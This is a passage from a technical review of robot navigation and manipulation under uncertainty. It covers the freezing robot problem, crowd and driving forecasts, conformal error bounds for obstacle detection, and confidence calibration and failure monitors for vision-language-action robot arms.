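Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. In a complex enough setting, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. The usual explanation was that forecasts become more uncertain the further ahead they extend. If a walker's velocity across a corridor is uncertain by 0.3 m/s either way, the walker's position after five seconds is uncertain by 1.5 metres either way, enough to span a 3-metre-wide corridor. Engineers had therefore tried to make forecasts more precise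 or to cap their width.

Trautman and Krause argued that this would not be enough, because a robot with perfect forecasts can freeze too. Trautman (2013) explains why in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. If the robot knows everyone's future path exactly and treats these paths as fixed, each additional person leaves it less floor, and at some density no free path remains. People walking shoulder to shoulder can block a robot even in a sparse crowd, although they would step apart to let it through.

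Their answer was to forecast the robot's path and everyone else's together. The method starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. It then lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two of them come close, multiplying it at each moment by

1 − *α*·exp(−*d*²/(2*h*²))

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *α* sets the strength of the effect, and *h* sets its range. With *α* = 0.99 and *h* = 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.87 at a distance of 1 metre, 0.40 at 0.5 metres and 0.01 at zero. The robot follows its own part of the most probable combination, in which everybody usually gives way a little.

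### A cafeteria at lunchtime

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria for *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. The robot was about the size of a human torso and wore a sun hat so that people would notice it. It had to cross 6 metres of floor. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

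The planner that expected people to make way was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. A similar planner that expected no cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. It often tried to avoid everyone by creeping along the walls, but it could not steer precisely enough. A simpler planner that moved straight ahead only when it predicted no collision was never unsafe, but it stopped making progress above 0.55 people per square metre.

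The difference between 19% and 63% exaggerates the benefit, because a larger share of the uncooperative planner's runs were in dense crowds. If the cooperative planner had faced the same mix of crowds and failed at the rate the paper reports for each density, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs. That is still half the other planner's rate, although this estimate relies on very few runs in the densest crowds. Both planners failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre.

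A robot that expects people to make way is dangerous when they don't. Trautman rejected a model in which everyone yields to whatever path the robot chooses, because it would make the robot aggressive. In the joint forecast, the robot yields too, and evidence can outweigh the expectation that people will cooperate. As the robot approaches someone who is not moving aside, the forecast changes and the robot steers around them. But the robot gets that evidence late, when it is already close to the person.

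### Badly sized forecasts in driving

Driverless cars have the same difficulty at higher speeds. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, by Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto and Toyota Research Institute, measured how forecasts that are too wide or too narrow affect a car's driving. They gave the same planner forecasts from two closely related neural networks, Trajectron++ and HAICU. HAICU can also use the perception system's uncertainty about what an object is, such as a 60% chance that it is a bicycle. The planner kept the car out of the region that, according to each forecast, had a chosen probability of containing another vehicle.

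In simulated traffic that reacted to the car, with forecasts reaching 8 seconds ahead, the car scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++ on a scale that combines several measures of driving. It scored 0.72 with a crude forecast that every vehicle would keep its present velocity, so it did worse with Trajectron++ than with this simple assumption. HAICU's advantage was that it gave higher probability to what the other vehicles went on to do, although its average position errors in this traffic were larger than those of Trajectron++.

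The researchers then made the forecasts narrower or wider without moving their centres:

| Forecast width | Score with HAICU | Progress along the route with HAICU | Score with Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Original | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Double | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The standard errors of the scores are between 0.03 and 0.06, so the small gains from halving the width could be due to chance. Doubling the width lowered both scores and did not make the car safer by the study's measure. With HAICU, the average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds, though that difference is also within the error. No width brought Trajectron++ near HAICU's score. Widening a forecast centred on the wrong path mostly blocks free road, and Shah and colleagues give an example in which Trajectron++ failed to predict that a nearby vehicle might turn right.

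The study attributes HAICU's success to better calibration and to its use of uncertainty about labels, but neither explanation is secure. The simulated traffic came without label probabilities, so HAICU could not use that feature in the driving test. The two networks also had the same calibration error, 0.13, in the 8-second forecasts. The study does show convincingly that a planner can drive much better with one forecaster than with another that makes smaller position errors.

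An earlier version of the work had found a much smaller effect. According to Toyota Research Institute's *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2024), the better predictions led to motion plans that differed only slightly. That test put the car back on its recorded route after every step, so a bad decision could not affect the next one.

### Faster forecasts and people who yield

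Recent work on mobile robots tries to adjust caution faster and to distinguish harmless surprises from dangerous ones. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) used a graphics processor to simulate 8,192 possible futures for a person at once. Their system produced a new forecast 125 times a second for one person and 11 times a second for five. Their wheeled robot drove among people at up to 1.1 m/s, much faster than the 2018 drone.

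With several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free space and the robot became too cautious, even though the planner penalised only positions with a collision risk of 10% or more. Lu and colleagues solved this by excluding fast movement from the forecasts for anyone the camera detected standing still. This frees a lot of floor space, but it makes the forecast overconfident when a standing person starts walking. The team also saw near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people behaving differently from the model.

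A person who steps aside for the robot departs from a forecast that assumed no reaction, but this surprise leaves the robot more room and doesn't call for more caution. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate whether each person is responding to the robot. They first trained a cautious controller among simulated people who ignored the robot, then trained a correction that lets the robot take more direct routes among people who yield. The robot applies more of the correction when the people near it and ahead of it seem to be yielding. If someone 1 metre ahead has a 10% chance of yielding and someone 4 metres ahead has a 90% chance, the nearer person counts four times as much and the robot applies 26% of the correction.

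They tested the controllers in simulated crowds of 20:

| Controller | Collisions when nobody yields | Path when everybody yields | Collisions when half yield | Path when half yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.8% | 16.2 m | 1.4% | 16.6 m |
| Trained only among people who yield | 40.5% | 10.7 m | 17.6% | 11.3 m |
| Adaptive | 4.5% | 11.0 m | 3.9% | 13.6 m |

The 40.5% shows how dangerous it is to count on cooperation that does not come. The adaptive controller avoids most of those collisions. In the mixed crowd, its shorter routes saved about 3 seconds per trip compared with the cautious controller but led to 26 more collisions per 1,000 trips. That is about one extra collision for every two minutes saved, a poor tradeoff unless the contacts are very gentle.

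Some of these collisions happen because the estimator misjudges people. In the crowd where nobody yielded, it classified people as yielding 12.6% of the time. Its overall accuracy fell from about 85% in the mixed crowd to 77% when people could switch between yielding and ignoring the robot during a run. Santjoko and colleagues also ran the controller on a real robot with virtual pedestrians. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials, but they told it which pedestrians would yield. They have not yet tested the estimator in control of a real robot.

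Other researchers use conformal methods to set the safety margin from recorded forecast errors. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) recalculates the margin based on how simulated people react to the robot's latest plan, and *CoCoNav* (2026) updates it while a four-legged robot walks.

### The delay before the robot becomes careful

All the methods that learn from a person's behaviour share the weakness that the robot can respond to something unexpected only after the person has done it. In the 2018 design, the robot starts out uncertain and gains confidence as the person behaves predictably, so it is least prepared for a sudden turn when the person has walked straight for a long time.

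In the two-value example, two steps to the left after three steps forward were enough to cut the probability of the high *β* to 3%. After ten steps forward, it would still be 87% after three steps to the left. Fisac and colleagues make old evidence count for less by letting the probabilities drift back toward equality between observations. If they drift a tenth of the way before each step, a single step to the left lowers the probability to about 27%, however long the person had walked straight. However, the robot can then never become as confident about people who really are predictable, and it gives them more room than they need.

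Some delay remains even with perfect forgetting. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s and a person beside it turns into its path at the same speed. The turn takes half a second to become clear, planning takes 0.1 seconds, and braking at 2 m/s² takes another half second. The person covers 1.1 metres in that time, so the robot must stay at least that far to the side of everyone it passes, however predictable they seem, or it may still be moving when they meet. If the robot moves at half the speed, it stops sooner and 0.85 metres is enough. Faster computing shortens only the planning time. It doesn't make the turn clear sooner, because a person walking at 1 m/s moves only about 3 centimetres between frames of the 30-frame-per-second camera that Lu and colleagues used, which is hard to distinguish from tracking error.

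Such a method would have had time to help in Tempe. Uber's car detected Herzberg more than three seconds before the last moment when it could have stopped within its braking limits, and her movement contradicted its predictions throughout. But the software deleted her earlier positions whenever it changed her label, and a robot needs a record of what it predicted and what happened to detect a surprise.

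Such a method could not have slowed the Waymo car in Santa Monica any earlier, because it would have had no movement to learn from until the girl emerged from behind the SUV.

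## Enlarging obstacles by the detector's measured error

A robot can widen its forecast of a person when the person's movements show that the forecast was wrong. But a chair doesn't move, so if the detector places it half a metre from where it stands, the robot may have no evidence of the error until it hits the chair. Engineers can measure the detector's errors beforehand, in rooms where they know where everything is, and make the robot treat every obstacle as larger by an amount based on those errors.

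*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) enlarged obstacles by the detector's measured error for a four-legged robot crossing unfamiliar rooms with a ready-made object-detection neural network. Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) extended the work under the same title, adding faster runs and a second type of perception model. The method, PwC, uses conformal prediction to determine how much to enlarge the obstacles.

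### Choosing the enlargement

Suppose engineers measure one error in each of *N* rooms. They want a bound that the error in the next room will exceed with a probability of at most *ε*. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 rooms and *ε* = 0.1, this is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so they take the 91st error. If it is 0.6 metres, the robot extends every detected obstacle by 0.6 metres on each side.

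If the new room comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls among the first 91 is 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th error would give only 89.1%, which is just too low. This proof works for any error distribution, whereas the shadows that Axelrod and colleagues drew around obstacles required a known kind of noise. The same formula can set the error bound for a safety filter or the point at which a robot arm asks a person for help.

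A stricter bound requires more rooms: at least 9 for a 10% failure rate, 99 for 1%, and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer rooms, the formula requires an error larger than any measured, so the only valid bound is infinite.

The 90.1% is also an average over all the sets of rooms the engineers could have picked, and their one set may have been unusually easy. Mei and colleagues therefore use a somewhat larger error, so that the bound achieves its stated rate for 99% of possible sets. With their 400 rooms and *ε* = 0.15, the basic formula gives the 341st-smallest error and the stricter version gives about the 357th.

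Nothing in this calculation uses the confidence that the detector reports. PwC uses that confidence only to pick the 15 most likely boxes in each view, and the size of the enlargement comes from measured distances. A detector that is often wrong gets a large bound even if it reports 99% confidence every time. Mei and colleagues also tried enlarging each box according to the detector's own doubt (one minus its confidence), and compared the two methods in simulation:

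| Enlargement based on | Collisions | Misdetections | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured errors (PwC) | 0% | 7% | 90% |
| The detector's own doubt | 3% | 67% | 97% |

A misdetection here means that the robot's map showed free space where there was an obstacle at any point in a run. The detector's uncertainty estimates predicted its errors poorly, so the second method left parts of obstacles uncovered in two thirds of the rooms.

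### The planner changes what the camera sees

Enlarging obstacles by an error bound changes how the robot drives, so a bound measured by comparing detections with the real obstacles on earlier drives may no longer hold. Once the chairs in its map are larger, the planner takes wider routes, and the camera sees the chairs from angles that were rare on those drives, where the detector may do worse. Measuring the errors again on the new routes gives a new bound, which changes the routes again. This distribution shift comes from the robot's own behaviour, so it occurs even if the rooms stay the same.

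PwC avoids the problem by leaving the planner out of the calibration. In each room, it runs the detector from a fixed set of positions and finds the smallest enlargement of the detector's boxes that covers every visible obstacle from all of them. That enlargement is the room's single error. If the boxes fall short by 0.9 metres from one position and fit well from all the others, the room's error is 0.9 metres.

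With *ε* = 0.15, the bound then holds from every position in the set in at least 85% of rooms, whichever route the planner chooses. The planner has to build its routes from these positions, because nobody has checked the ones in between. A smaller set is quicker to check but makes routes harder to find. When Mei and colleagues cut the set from 2,000 positions to 1,050, the robot reached its goal in 47% of rooms instead of 90%.

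A bound that covers the whole room also lets the robot recover some space. If the enlarged boxes from every view contain the real chair, their overlap does too, and the robot can treat everything outside that overlap as free. This would be unsafe with a bound that held only for single views. If each view had an independent 5% chance of leaving part of a chair uncovered, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 views did so, and the robot would remove that part of the chair from its map.

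Like FASTER, the planner commits only to movements that can end safely in space the robot has seen to be free.

### Results in simulated rooms

The simulated rooms measured 8 by 8 metres and contained one to five chairs, with the goal about 7 metres from the start. The bound for a 15% failure rate was 0.75 metres, so a chair 0.6 metres square takes up a square 2.1 metres wide in the robot's map, about 12 times its real area.

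For comparison, Mei and colleagues also applied conformal prediction to errors averaged over the positions in each room. This gave a bound of only 0.05 metres, because the detector is accurate from most positions. They tested both methods in 100 new rooms, and then again after making the planner give ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal:

| Method | Planner's weight on the goal | Collisions | Misdetections |
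|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | Normal | 14% | 54% |
| Average error | Ten times normal | 2% | 64% |
| PwC | Normal | 0% | 0% |
| PwC | Ten times normal | 0% | 2% |

The averaged bound was meant to keep misdetections below 15%, but the actual rate was far higher. Its collision rate also depended heavily on a planner setting unrelated to perception. The paper gives PwC's misdetection rate as 0% in this comparison and 7% in the earlier one, but both are within the limit.

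PwC left the robot short of its goal in 10% of rooms, compared with 3% for the method based on the detector's doubt. At the losses assumed earlier, 20 units for a stop and 1,000 for a collision, ten unfinished trips add up to a loss of 200 units and three collisions to 3,000. The extra caution is worthwhile unless the collisions are very mild, which they may be for a slow robot among chairs.

Improving the detector reduces the cost, but the rooms used for retraining cannot also serve for calibration:

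| Rooms for retraining | Rooms for calibration | Enlargement | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.75 m | 90% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

The detector in the last row had the most retraining, but so few rooms were left that the stricter formula uses about the 94th of 100 errors instead of the 86th.

Because the boxes' sides are parallel to the walls, they fit badly around chairs that stand at an angle. When the researchers rotated the chairs and checked a different set of positions, the bound rose to 1.10 metres and the robot sometimes got stuck. They then replaced the boxes with a model that predicts how far each point in the room is from the nearest surface. With the same kind of calibration, this raised the rate of reaching the goal by at least 40% without causing collisions.

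### Results on a real robot

Mei and colleagues next tested a Unitree Go1, a robot about the size of a dog, in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. They kept the 0.73-metre bound from simulation because they expected it to hold on the real robot. The detector used depth measurements, which differ less between simulation and reality than ordinary images do. In passages 1.8 metres wide, enlarging the obstacles left the robot about 0.4 metres of space.

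Moving at an average of 0.4 m/s, the robot with PwC collided in 3 of 30 runs (10%). This is within the 15% limit, but the true rate could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. With the averaged bound, which was only 0.02 metres, the robot hit a chair in half of the runs.

The averaged bound led to misdetections in every run, and PwC reduced them by 93.3%, to about 2 runs in 30. So at least one of PwC's three collisions probably happened while the map was correct. The guarantee assumes that the robot knows its own position and can follow its plan, but a real robot can fail at both.

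The researchers then raised the average speed to 1.5 m/s, which cut a typical trip from 28 seconds to 8 and increased the distance the robot covered between plans from 0.4 metres to 1.2. In 15 new rooms, it collided three times with PwC and ten times with the averaged bound. PwC's collision rate of 20% is above the 15% limit, but a true rate of 15% would produce three or more collisions about 40% of the time, so this does not refute the guarantee. The robot reached its goal in only eight of the 15 rooms with PwC. It reached the goal in five with the averaged bound, because its more frequent collisions also kept it from arriving.

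### What the guarantee leaves out

The 15% limit applies to rooms, so the risk can vary greatly from one room to another. If the detector cannot handle the glass table in someone's living room, the robot may risk hitting it on every trip. The guarantee would still hold if such tables were rare enough, but it would not protect the people who own them. Lowering the limit to 1% would take at least 459 calibration rooms under the stricter formula, more than Mei and colleagues had, and the enlargement would have to match the largest detector error in any of those rooms.

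New rooms also have to resemble the calibration rooms. The real chairs were new to the detector, but they were still chairs on a flat floor. The calibration gives no assurance about a staircase. It gives none about a cat either, because the method assumes that obstacles stay still. The rotated chairs suggest how much a modest change can matter. A robot that used the 0.75-metre bound in rooms that needed 1.10 metres would leave up to 35 centimetres uncovered, and no one could detect the shortfall from the bound alone.

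Enlarging the boxes works well when the detector misplaces an object, but badly when it misses one. Suppose the boxes are off by at most 0.5 metres in 92 of 100 calibration rooms, and the detector misses a chair in the other eight. In those eight rooms, the nearest box would have to grow by 4 metres to cover the chair.

| Permitted failure rate | Error used | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91st | 0.5 m at most |
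| 5% | 96th | 4 m |

At 10%, the robot moves freely but has no protection from the missed chairs. At 5%, one detected chair in the middle of the room fills the entire map, so the robot cannot move. Changing the enlargement cannot solve this. The robot needs a better detector, or a sensor that registers any solid object without having to recognise it.

### Allowing for changed conditions

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) deals with changes that a robot can observe, such as heavier traffic. It applies conformal prediction to forecasts of moving obstacles. A neural network trained on several traffic conditions generates artificial forecast errors to match the current conditions, and the planner uses these to compute its error bound. The planner then adds an allowance to the bound for the difference between generated and real errors. If each real error can exceed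 its generated counterpart by at most 0.1 metres, adding 0.1 metres restores the guarantee.

The test used a simulated car that had to get past two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. Ten test settings differed from the original calibration conditions by increasing amounts, and the network had learned from only five of them. With the allowance, the bounds met the 90% target in all ten settings and the car almost never collided. With a bound from the original conditions, the car collided often when it had to follow one plan to the end. It also collided when the bound came from generated errors without the allowance. Replanning prevented many of the collisions even where the bound was too small, so the allowance matters most for a robot that is already committed to its movement.

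The method's weak point is the size of the allowance. Rahaman and colleagues accept that nobody can determine it without some prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few recordings made in the new conditions, or from the most similar conditions on record, so the method does not cover a change unlike anything seen before. Generating enough errors also slowed the method, raising the computing time from 42 milliseconds per step to as much as half a second, while the simulated car took a step every 125 milliseconds.

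Adaptive conformal methods enlarge the margin whenever an error exceeds it and shrink it otherwise, so they do not need to estimate the change. If a margin grows by 9 centimetres after each miss and shrinks by 1 centimetre after every other forecast, it settles where one error in ten exceeds it, whatever the conditions. The robot in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* learned to use such margins among pedestrians. In familiar conditions it succeeded in 96.93% of trials, with 3.72 times fewer collisions than earlier methods. But because the margin grows only after a miss, it may grow too late to prevent a collision.

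### Different bounds for ice and dry ground

Van Dolderen's filter varied its margin from place to place. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, similarly compute separate conformal bounds for different surroundings. They measure errors in the robot's own motion, such as sliding further on ice than its model predicts. Their software groups past movements by speed, command and what the camera shows of the ground ahead, then applies the conformal formula within each group.

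They tested a simulated robot on four maps with slippery areas, where its movements were 30% larger than its model predicted. The table shows how often the robot's next state was inside the predicted region, with a target of 90%, and how many of 30 trips per map succeeded:

| Bound | Normal ground | Slippery ground | Trips without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 90% | 6% | 0–33% |
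| One for all conditions | 100% | 62–72% | 0% |
| Separate for each group | 91% | 91–94% | 100% |

The single bound was too small on slippery ground and much too large elsewhere. On normal ground, its regions had 40 to 53 times the necessary volume. Because the regions cover position and velocity in two directions each, they were about two and a half times as wide as necessary in each of the four dimensions. Every plan the robot considered seemed to end in a collision, so its planner could not favour the safe ones and headed for the goal. Too much caution can therefore cause collisions unless the robot is programmed to stop when it finds no acceptable plan.

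The separate bounds came entirely from other maps, so the robot did not have to slide on a particular patch of ice to learn that it was slippery. But Marques and Berenson assume that the robot detects obstacles perfectly and that surfaces which look alike are equally slippery, so black ice that looks like wet asphalt would end up in the wrong group. The method also needed 176,000 to 242,000 recorded movements, which are easy to collect in simulation but hard to collect on a real robot.

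The guarantee covers only the next movement, which in this test lasted a twentieth of a second. The risks of successive movements can add up, as they can with the 1% limit that Fisac and colleagues' drone applied to each moment. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, put the total risk over *k* steps at no more than *kα*, where *α* is the limit per step. At 10% per step, this bound reaches 100% after ten steps, or half a second, and so guarantees nothing. Keeping the bound for 20 steps to 10% requires a limit of 0.5% per step and at least 199 calibration cases in every group. PwC avoids this accumulation by using the worst error in a whole room, and Rahaman and colleagues by using the worst error in a whole trip.

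### Planning with an inaccurate model of the robot

In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) also calibrate over whole trips, for robots whose motion cannot be modelled accurately. They take 100 planning problems, each with its own obstacles, start and goal. For each problem they make ten plans with the inaccurate model, run them on the true system, and record the largest gap between a planned and an actual state. The conformal formula turns the 100 gaps into a bound. The planner then adds the bound to the radius of every obstacle and subtracts it from the radius of the goal. With a bound of 1 metre, an obstacle's radius grows from 2 metres to 3, and a goal's radius shrinks from 5 metres to 4. Any planner that can handle the new boundaries will work, including one that does not account for uncertainty.

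The tests used a simulated drone with a learned motion model and random disturbances. About 80% of the plans brought the drone to its goal without a collision when the target was set at 30%, and all of them did when it was set at 90%. A planner that used the original boundaries succeeded about 55% of the time on the same problems. The success rate exceeds the target because a drone that strays beyond the bound doesn't necessarily hit anything.

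These rates count only the problems for which the planner found a plan within the tighter boundaries, and it found plans for fewer problems as the target rose. The guarantee is an average over problems, as PwC's is over rooms. The ten plans per problem may not include the one with the largest gap. When the planner finds no plan, the method gives the drone no commands. That is safe before take-off, but a drone already in the air needs a backup like FASTER's.

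## Robot arms run by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot arm by turning every camera image into a movement. It does this even when the image is unlike anything in its training data, so the arm always gets a command, whereas a drone gets none when its planner finds no acceptable path. Developers build the model by further training an image-and-text network on recorded robot demonstrations. It can then follow written instructions, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", without a separate program for each task. *SAFE* (2025), a study of detecting these models' failures, reports success rates as high as 80–90% on familiar tasks but only 30–60% on new ones.

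### From an image to a chunk of commands

A command for a single arm is usually seven numbers. Three move the hand, three turn it, and one opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA, a freely available model, chooses these numbers much as a language model chooses words. It divides the range of each number into a fixed set of values, computes a probability for every value, and picks the most probable one. Another widely used model, π0, starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a smooth movement, so it doesn't compute a probability for each value.

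Many models produce an action chunk, a short sequence of commands, all at once. According to *FailureSpot* (2026), π0 predicts 50 commands and its variant π0-FAST predicts 10, and both execute the first five before processing a new image. In *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), the robot executes only the first command in each chunk. In *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the robot normally executes all eight.

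Generating commands in chunks saves computing time because the model doesn't have to run for every command. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 milliseconds for one run of the newer model π0.5 on a data-centre graphics card. At 20 commands per second, each command lasts 50 milliseconds, so the model cannot keep up if it has to run once per command. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that chunks also make the motion more coherent.

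The disadvantage is that the arm moves without new information until the chunk ends. The table assumes 20 commands per second, 67 milliseconds of computing and a hand moving at 0.25 m/s:

| Commands executed per image | Age of the image when the last command ends | Distance moved on that image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 s | 5 cm |
| 8 | 0.47 s | 10 cm |
| 32 | 1.67 s | 40 cm |

The program, rather than momentum, commits the arm to finishing a chunk of actions. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² stops within 2 centimetres, so a separate monitor could interrupt a chunk at almost any point. Without a monitor, the arm will finish the chunk even if the object has slipped out of its gripper.

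### Carrying an empty gripper to the plate

Liu, Zhang and colleagues show a simulated run in which a robot tries to pick up a black bowl, misses it, and then carries its empty gripper along the usual route to the plate. The model receives new images between chunks of actions but continues as if the robot held the bowl.

To measure how often models recover from such mistakes, the researchers used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They ran four VLA models and two models that also learn to predict how a scene will change. From the failures, they built 2,178 starting situations in which the task was still possible. Each model then had ten attempts at each situation, with up to 26 seconds per attempt to finish the task.

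The table averages their results over four groups of tasks. OpenVLA-OFT is a later variant of OpenVLA.

| What recovery requires | OpenVLA-OFT | Range over the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Trying again, with the object where it was | 48% | 15–48% |
| Changing the grasp, because the object has shifted or tipped | 26% | 15–26% |
| Putting the object back into a usable position first | 14% | 10–16% |
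| Clearing away something else that now blocks the task | 5% | 0–5% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed 97% of the ordinary LIBERO tasks but recovered in only 23% of these situations. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the situations come from runs that had already gone wrong. But even in the first row, where the object is untouched and the task is almost the original one, the best model failed more than half the time. The arm may have been in an unusual pose, and models trained mostly on successful demonstrations have few examples of how to continue from there.

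Recovery became less frequent in every group of tasks as the number of commands per image rose from 4 to 32, so looking more often helped. Giving OpenVLA-OFT earlier images from the run raised its average recovery rate from 23% to 27%, probably because it could then compare the scene with its earlier state. Training on 3,184 recoveries performed by human operators raised the average only to 25%, and success on the ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 97.1% to 96.6%.

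Repeated attempts often made things worse. In one example, a bowl stood in front of a wine bottle, and the arm kept reaching for the bottle and pushing the bowl instead of moving it aside. In another run, the researchers saved the simulator's state once a second and restarted the model from each saved state. The model finished the task from both states saved before the failure and from none saved after it. Stopping early can therefore leave the robot or a person able to fix the problem.

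### Confidence before the first movement

If a robot's confidence fell when it was about to fail, it could stop early. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested whether the probabilities that token-based models like OpenVLA assign to their commands reliably predict success. It measured confidence as the average probability of the values the model chose. For example, if the gripper value has a probability of 0.99 and the six motion values have 0.80 each, the confidence is 0.83.

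They recorded this number before the first movement and compared it with whether the whole task succeeded. All the tests were in simulation, with 500 runs for each model and group of tasks. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, with the success rate in brackets:

| Model | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8.8 (83%) | 6.0 (88%) | 15.1 (76%) | 38.1 (53%) |
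| MolmoAct | 11.3 (86%) | 4.6 (94%) | 12.9 (85%) | 17.5 (77%) |
| UniVLA | 16.2 (97%) | 8.2 (96%) | 11.6 (96%) | 13.4 (93%) |
| NORA | 9.9 (89%) | 21.0 (96%) | 6.5 (88%) | 18.4 (67%) |

The success rates indicate which of these errors are dangerous. UniVLA succeeded in 97% of the spatial tasks, so overconfidence can account for at most 3 of its 16 points of error. The rest is underconfidence, which would make a robot needlessly cautious. OpenVLA was overconfident on the long tasks, with an average confidence of about 91% and a success rate of 53%. A robot that relied on that confidence would start nearly every long task and fail almost half of them.

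Waiting for more information improves the model's confidence estimate, but only for a while. Zollo and Zemel followed OpenVLA through three groups of tasks and found that its calibration error fell sharply until about the middle of a run, then levelled off or rose again. The model's probabilities describe how sure it is of its next command, not the chance that the task will succeed. If a bottle has already fallen over, the model can still assign a high probability to moving the gripper toward the rack. The robot also cannot tell exactly when it is halfway through, because Zollo and Zemel calculated progress from the length of the finished run, which is unknown while the robot is still working.

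The study also tested two corrections that need little computation. One is to word the instruction in 20 different ways, compute a confidence for each version, and average the results. The robot still carries out the original instruction. For OpenVLA, this reduced the error from 8.8 to 5.3 points on spatial tasks, from 6.0 to 3.6 on object tasks and from 15.1 to 11.6 on goal tasks. For the other three models, the error on spatial tasks changed by less than one point, and MolmoAct's rose slightly. The rewording also affected the movements that OpenVLA proposed. Its first movement exactly matched the one it proposed for the original instruction in only 10 to 43% of cases, although most differences were small.

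The other correction adjusts each of the seven probabilities separately. A gripper command appears in nearly every demonstration, while a large turn of the wrist may be rare, so the model may be overconfident about one and not the other. Zollo and Zemel found that the calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the seven numbers. They replaced each probability *p* with

1 / (1 + exp(−(*αp* + *β*)))

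and used a fifth of the runs to choose a separate *α* and *β* for each number. In some cases this reduced the error by almost 20% compared with a single correction for the overall confidence. Neither method changes what the arm does.

These results may not carry over to real robots. Zollo and Zemel estimate that a comparable study on physical machines would take thousands of runs. They also tested the models mostly on the kinds of tasks used in training, where calibration is usually best.

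### Telling failures from successes

Good calibration isn't enough for a monitor to detect failures. A robot that succeeds in half its runs and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no warning of which runs will fail. If the same robot reported 98% before every success and 97% before every failure, it would be badly calibrated, but an alarm set between those two values would catch every failure. Applying one correction formula to every run's confidence usually leaves the runs ranked in the same order, so it can improve calibration without making failures easier to pick out.

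Researchers measure this second ability with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detected failures against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A test with 42 failures and 58 successes has 2,436 pairs of one failure and one success, and guessing would rank about 1,218 of them correctly.

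*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested OpenVLA's confidence on failed and successful runs of the long LIBERO tasks. The model's own confidence scored 0.45, no better than chance. Godwin then trained the model on the outcomes of earlier simulated runs, using pairs of images from a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. The training penalised the model unless its confidence in the successful run was at least 0.2 higher than in the failed one. For example, confidences of 0.85 in the successful run and 0.80 in the failed one gave a penalty of (0.2 − 0.05)² = 0.0225, while 0.90 and 0.65 gave no penalty.

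This raised the AUROC to 0.74, averaged over three training runs. The untrained model's score used the least certain of the seven numbers, while the 0.74 used their average. But when Godwin used the least certain number for both, the score still rose from 0.45 to 0.73.

Mean task success fell from 58% to 55%. The three trained versions completed 58, 54 and 53 of the 100 test runs, so the drop could be due to chance. The training could also plausibly have caused it, since it changes the probabilities that select the arm's movements. Failed runs contain many correct movements, and the training may have made the model less likely to choose them.

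Adding a small separate detector without changing the model avoids that risk. Godwin trained a simple formula to predict failure from the numbers inside the network. The formula scored 0.64, and task success stayed at 58%. The 95% interval for the difference between this method and retraining the whole model runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so the test does not establish that retraining is better.

*SAFE* supports using a model's internal state to predict failure. On the same group of tasks, OpenVLA's average action probability scored 0.44 at predicting failure on familiar tasks and 0.52 on new ones, while a small network that read the model's internal state scored 0.73 on both. OpenVLA's internal state therefore contains information about likely failures that its action probabilities lack.

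### A monitor that checks the next chunk

A runtime monitor turns such a score into an alarm while the robot is working. Liu, Qing and colleagues built one whose inputs are the current camera images and the chunk of commands that the VLA model proposes.

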